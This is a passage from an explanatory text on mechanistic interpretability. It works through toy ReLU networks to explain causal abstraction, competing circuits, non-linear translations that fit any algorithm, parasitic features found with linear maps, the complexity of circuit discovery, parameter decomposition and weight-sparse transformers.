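- A second translation ω turns interventions on whole groups of units into interventions on H.

H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω translates,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where Lᵢ is the network after the intervention and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. A researcher can change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change first and then run the algorithm. The two routes must end in the same place.

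### A two-step algorithm in a small network

Geiger and colleagues use an example from animal psychology. A chimpanzee or a child sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. A natural algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (call this B1) and whether the second pair does (B2), and then answers yes if B1 and B2 agree.

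A small ReLU network on their pattern takes four inputs, each 0 or 1:

- First layer: u1 = max(0, x1 − x2), u2 = max(0, x2 − x1), u3 = max(0, x3 − x4), u4 = max(0, x4 − x3).
- Second layer, writing a for u1 + u2 and b for u3 + u4: max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a and b.
- Output: add the first two of these, subtract 0.99 times the last two, and apply ReLU. The answer is yes if the output is 0.

u1 and u2 are both 0 if the first two inputs match, and one of them is 1 if the inputs differ. The pair therefore corresponds to B1, with equal values meaning "match", and u3 and u4 correspond to B2 in the same way. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second layer.

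For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so a is 0 and b is 1. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the answer is no. Suppose a researcher then runs the network on (1, 0, 0, 0), which gives u1 = 1 and u2 = 0, and pastes those two values into the first run. Both a and b are then 1, the output is max(0, 0 − 1.98) = 0, and the answer changes to yes. The algorithm gives the same result, because changing B1 from "match" to "differ" makes both pairs differ. The network and the algorithm also agree for every other swap of this kind, since the later layers use only a and b.

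Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When researchers trained a network on a version of this task, they could not match the algorithm to groups of units, but they could match it to the values in a layer after rotating them, much as adding and subtracting two units separates lipstick from wild boars. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation so that as many swaps as possible give the answer the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that do so is called the interchange-intervention accuracy, and researchers usually report it as their evidence that a network implements an algorithm.

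### Several descriptions of one network

An algorithm can match a network well without being the only one that does. Researchers either find a circuit (a subset of units that reproduces some behaviour) and then interpret it, or start from an algorithm and search the network for it. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found many incompatible circuits and algorithms that fitted the same small network equally well. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, count this lack of uniqueness among the main objections to causal abstraction.

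A network with four units is enough to show how two circuits can compete. Suppose it has to report high risk when exactly one of two biomarkers is raised:

- v1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and v2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- v3 = max(0, x1 + x2) and v4 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- score = v1 + v2 + v3 − 2·v4, with high risk at 0.5 or above

The score is 2 if exactly one biomarker is raised and 0 otherwise. Units v1 and v2 alone give 1 and 0 in the same cases, and so do v3 and v4 alone. Each pair therefore reproduces every decision without the other, but needs both of its units to do so. The first pair checks whether one biomarker exceeds the other. The second counts the raised biomarkers and resets the count to zero if both are raised, although "checks for at least one, but not both" describes it equally well.

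Experiments that delete units can mislead here about which units a circuit needs. Deleting v1 from the whole network changes no decision, yet the first circuit fails without it. Deleting v4 causes an error when both biomarkers are raised, although the first circuit doesn't need v4.

In this case it is sensible to accept both descriptions, because the network works out the answer twice. Accepting both is harder to justify when two accounts assign contradictory roles to the same units. Geiger and colleagues suggest preferring the account that better predicts what a system will do in new situations, so a researcher can't choose between accounts using only the cases that both were built to fit.

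### Translations that can match anything

Rotation is a limited kind of translation, and Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that shows what a less limited kind allows. The circuit computes D1, whether the first pair matches, and D2, the final answer, which it calculates from all four inputs in a single step. The output copies D2. No part of the circuit records whether the second pair matches, but D1 and D2 agree exactly when it does. A researcher can therefore define B2 as "D1 and D2 agree", and the circuit then counts as running the two-step algorithm. However, a simple change to B1 in the algorithm now corresponds to both resetting D1 and replacing the rule for D2.

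Sutter and colleagues prove that without limits on the translation, this always works. Any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task, under these assumptions:

- Someone could in principle list the possible inputs, as with texts or digital images.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different values.
- In every layer, some set of values leads to each possible output.
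- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's steps.

Roughly speaking, an unrestricted translation can act as a look-up table. Each input leaves a distinct trace in a layer, so the table can list the values of the algorithm's variables for every trace, and where a swap has to land to produce the right answer. Ana's description of applications as "the sort the network approves" did the same for a loan decision.

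Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this is a practical problem too. In one task, language models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone (the right answer is Juana). The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tried to match this algorithm to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using reversible neural networks to translate between the two.

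They matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, whose weights were random, so the translation must have been doing the task itself. They also matched it, less accurately, to the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer translation gave nearly perfect scores throughout training. Linear translations approached a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

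A smaller experiment on the task with two pairs gave similar results. Accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with linear translations, but not with non-linear ones. Such a drop would normally suggest that the network had stopped storing the two comparisons separately. So a conclusion about where a network stores something can depend on which translations the researcher allows.

A third algorithm, however, which copies the first object and then computes the answer, stayed at about 50% under every kind of translation, apparently because the translating networks were too small. More importantly, the translation's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new cases.

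### Restricting the translations

One reply is therefore to require that the match between algorithm and network also hold on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues accept that, if translations are unrestricted, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm in a minimal sense, but they argue that not every such claim explains something. If a child solves a task by comparing comparisons, she should still cope when arrows replace the faces. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located by linear translations helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as a price question that switches from dollars to Turkish lira.

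The other common reply is to allow only linear translations. This rules out the look-up table, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found exceptions. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's position in the size of a pattern rather than its direction. The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking the limits on translations from linguistic theory instead, so that researchers state in advance which translations would count.

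Sutter, Yao and colleagues reported in *Parasite Features* (November 2026) that linear translations can also mislead. They call a part parasitic if it links two unrelated directions in a network, one that separates the inputs and another that happens to control the output.

Suppose a layer of a language model contains a number g, which is −1 for sentences about a man and 1 for sentences about a woman, and a number n, which makes the next verb singular if negative and plural if positive. The model never uses g to choose the verb. Both "the man" and "the woman" give n = −0.5, so the verb is singular. A researcher defines a new variable, g + n, and changes it by moving both numbers equally. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. Replacing the man's sum with the woman's therefore adds 1 to each number in the man's sentence, which makes n 0.5 and the verb plural. The researcher seems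 to have found a part that makes verbs agree with gender, although the model contains no such rule.

Sutter and colleagues found this nonsensical rule in Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map of just two dimensions. Nobody would seriously propose the rule, so it does little harm. Their second case is more worrying because a published benchmark had suggested it as a real mechanism. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a 1 from the ones column. If Llama-3.1-8B stores the carry as a variable, pasting in its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible translation found one.

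They then removed the two dimensions it had found, which lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The supposed carry could control the answer, but the model barely needed it to add. In a plot of the two dimensions, the direction that separated the inputs was also at right angles to the one that changed the answer, whereas the two lined up for a real grammatical feature. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that models can compensate for missing parts, so the small loss isn't proof. Still, a high score for swaps is clearly not enough, and researchers should also check that the network uses the part when nobody is interfering with it.

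### How hard it is to find circuits

Even with the right definition, a researcher still has to search for the parts. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, apply the approach of Barceló and colleagues to circuits in ordinary layered networks. They ask which units matter, whereas the earlier work was about inputs.

| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
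|---|---|---|
| Do k units or fewer reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can deleting k units or fewer change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k units from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many circuits reproduce the output? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and contains one unit known to be essential? | P | unknown |

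The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. It also remains hard when the goal is only a circuit close to the smallest possible size, since Adolfi and colleagues rule out several kinds of guaranteed approximation. Finding a circuit that works for one input is a different and probably easier problem than finding one that works for all inputs. This difference, shown between the columns in the first row of the table, helps explain why some circuits look right on a test set but fail elsewhere.

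The last row describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. One way to find such a circuit is to delete units in turn until the answer changes, then restore the last one. In the biomarker network, the input (1, 0) has a score of 2. Deleting v1 lowers the score to 1, deleting v2 leaves it there, and deleting v3 lowers it to 0, which changes the answer. Restoring v3 leaves a circuit of v3, which is essential, and v4, which is unnecessary because it outputs 0 for this input. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automated method, which deletes components one at a time, succeeds as often as it does because it is well suited to finding such circuits.

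These are worst-case results, and the questions could be easier for trained networks, although Adolfi and colleagues say that the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They recommend relaxing the question rather than giving up. For a single input, some of the hard questions can be translated into a standard logic problem for which good software exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a related method for automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

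### Splitting the weights into simpler parts

Most of this work looks for meaning in the values that units take, which are the results of a network's computation. The weights determine how the network computes those values. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains that weights are appealing to study because each one connects the same two units in every context, so someone who could read the weights could read a network like a computer program.

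A list of connections between concepts can be misleading when the concepts overlap. In the earlier example of three concepts sharing two units, a later layer that reads the first concept also picks up −0.5 from the second, which ReLU then removes. The list would include that −0.5, even though it arises only because the concepts share units.

Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights themselves. Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and look for shorter-acting pieces, each a list of the same length, that meet three conditions:

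- Faithfulness: the pieces add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Simplicity: each piece is itself as simple as possible.

For example, suppose a layer receives an amount of lipstick and an amount of wild boar, and produces two units with the values lipstick + boar and lipstick − boar. Its weights and two possible pieces are:

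| | Lipstick to unit 1 | Boar to unit 1 | Lipstick to unit 2 | Boar to unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Lipstick piece | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boar piece | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The pieces add up to the original layer. Each piece handles only one thing, although both units respond to two. For a picture with lipstick and no boar, removing the boar piece doesn't change the layer's result.

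Faithfulness gives this approach an advantage over methods that train a second network to imitate the first. If the pieces add up to the weights, someone who studies all of them is studying the network itself. But faithfulness isn't enough, because anyone can split a list of numbers into random lists that add up to it. The other two conditions have to pick out the meaningful splits, and whether they do has to be tested.

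Braun and colleagues used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered for each input, kept only the most important ones, and trained these to reproduce the original output. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, met the same three conditions in a different way that scales better. Christensen and Riggs Smith (2025) extended the method to transformers. In a toy model of an induction head, they recovered the expected two steps, which is a fair test of the method because the answer was already known. In GPT-2-small, they located pieces for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". Finding a golf piece in a real model is encouraging, but it accounts for a tiny part of what the model does.

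The newest version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), decomposes an entire small language model. It tests the pieces more strictly than earlier versions did, by searching for the combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage. The decomposed model behaves similarly to the original, and the paper describes the pieces as highly interpretable. Pieces in the attention layers have specific roles but typically span several heads, so a single head, like a single neuron, is not a natural unit of meaning.

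The researchers also changed the model's behaviour by editing its parameters by hand. This is better evidence than a plausible label, because they had to know what a part did before they could edit it to get the effect they wanted. A commenter on the Alignment Forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubted that transformers in general are sparse enough to be explained completely in this way, but allowed that small ones might be.

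### Training networks with few connections

Developers can train a network to be easier to interpret, instead of trying to separate the parts of a dense one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) force most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so each unit has only a few connections. They then prune the trained model until only the part needed for a particular simple task remains.

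On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. They were sufficient for the tasks and also necessary, because deleting only their few units from the full model severely damaged its performance. This deletion test would have revealed a parasitic part like the carry in Llama, which the model did not need in order to add.

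The comparison holds the loss equal, so it doesn't show that forcing more weights to zero makes a model of a given size less capable as well as more interpretable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not got past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Enlarging a circuit could also make it more accurate, so its size depends on how much error a reader will accept.

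They have a partial answer for existing dense models. Alongside a sparse model, they train "bridges", linear maps that convert the values in a dense model's layers into the sparse model's values and back, so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. A researcher could then study a circuit in the sparse model and test the finding in the dense one. But the bridges are translations too, so the warning from *Parasite Features* applies to them: a change made through a bridge may have the right effect by a route that the dense model doesn't normally use.

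Even when a sparse circuit is readable, its individual weights may mean little on their own, because a weight can belong to several circuits and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one by one in a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models pass both of its checks for whether a weight has its own explanation, compared with far fewer in the dense models.

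The paper adds that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so a large fraction of all the weights have explanations. That is true, but the combined figure can overstate how much of the network a reader understands. If 99% of the weights were zero and only half of the rest had explanations, 99.5% of the weights would count as interpretable, although a reader would understand only half of the nonzero connections. The zeros are still useful, because each one guarantees that two units don't affect each other directly. The missing connections in a neural additive model are useful for the same reason.

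### Meaningful parts and the length of the calculation

Weight-sparse transformers come closest to Lipton's decomposability, since many of their individual weights can be explained. Parameter decomposition meets a looser version, in which the pieces it splits the parameters into have meanings, even if individual weights don't. Causal abstraction requires even less, because a researcher can match one variable in one layer to one step of an algorithm and leave the rest of the network unexplained.

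None of these methods makes a whole language model simulatable. Even if a decomposition of the 7-billion-parameter model needed only 1% of the weights for each token, a person would have to do about 140 million operations per token, which would take more than four years at one operation per second. A single circuit can be small enough to simulate. If a dense model's circuit had 1,600 connections and the sparse model's had 100, a person could work through the sparse one in a few minutes. But they would be simulating the model's behaviour on only one narrow task, and would need to know in advance that the input belonged to that task.

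Coverage is harder to judge because each method measures it differently. Gao and colleagues report circuits for a set of simple tasks, which reveal little about how their models produce other text. Whether or not an experiment with Llama finds a match for a carry, the result concerns only two-digit sums. The pieces in parameter decomposition are meant to account for the whole network, but the model it has covered is small. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is far larger and has labelled concepts built in, though it also relies on unlabelled ones and a residual.

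Researchers who want to cover the whole of an existing model often build a replacement instead. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that replaces some of a language model's layers and uses units that are easier to label. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, the best transcoder had about 79 units active at a time and picked the right token 59% of the time, in line with earlier work. At that accuracy, it would get ten tokens in a row right about once in 200 attempts if its errors were independent. A circuit found in such a replacement may well exist in the original model too, but researchers have to test this by changing the matching values in the original and checking that its output changes as predicted.
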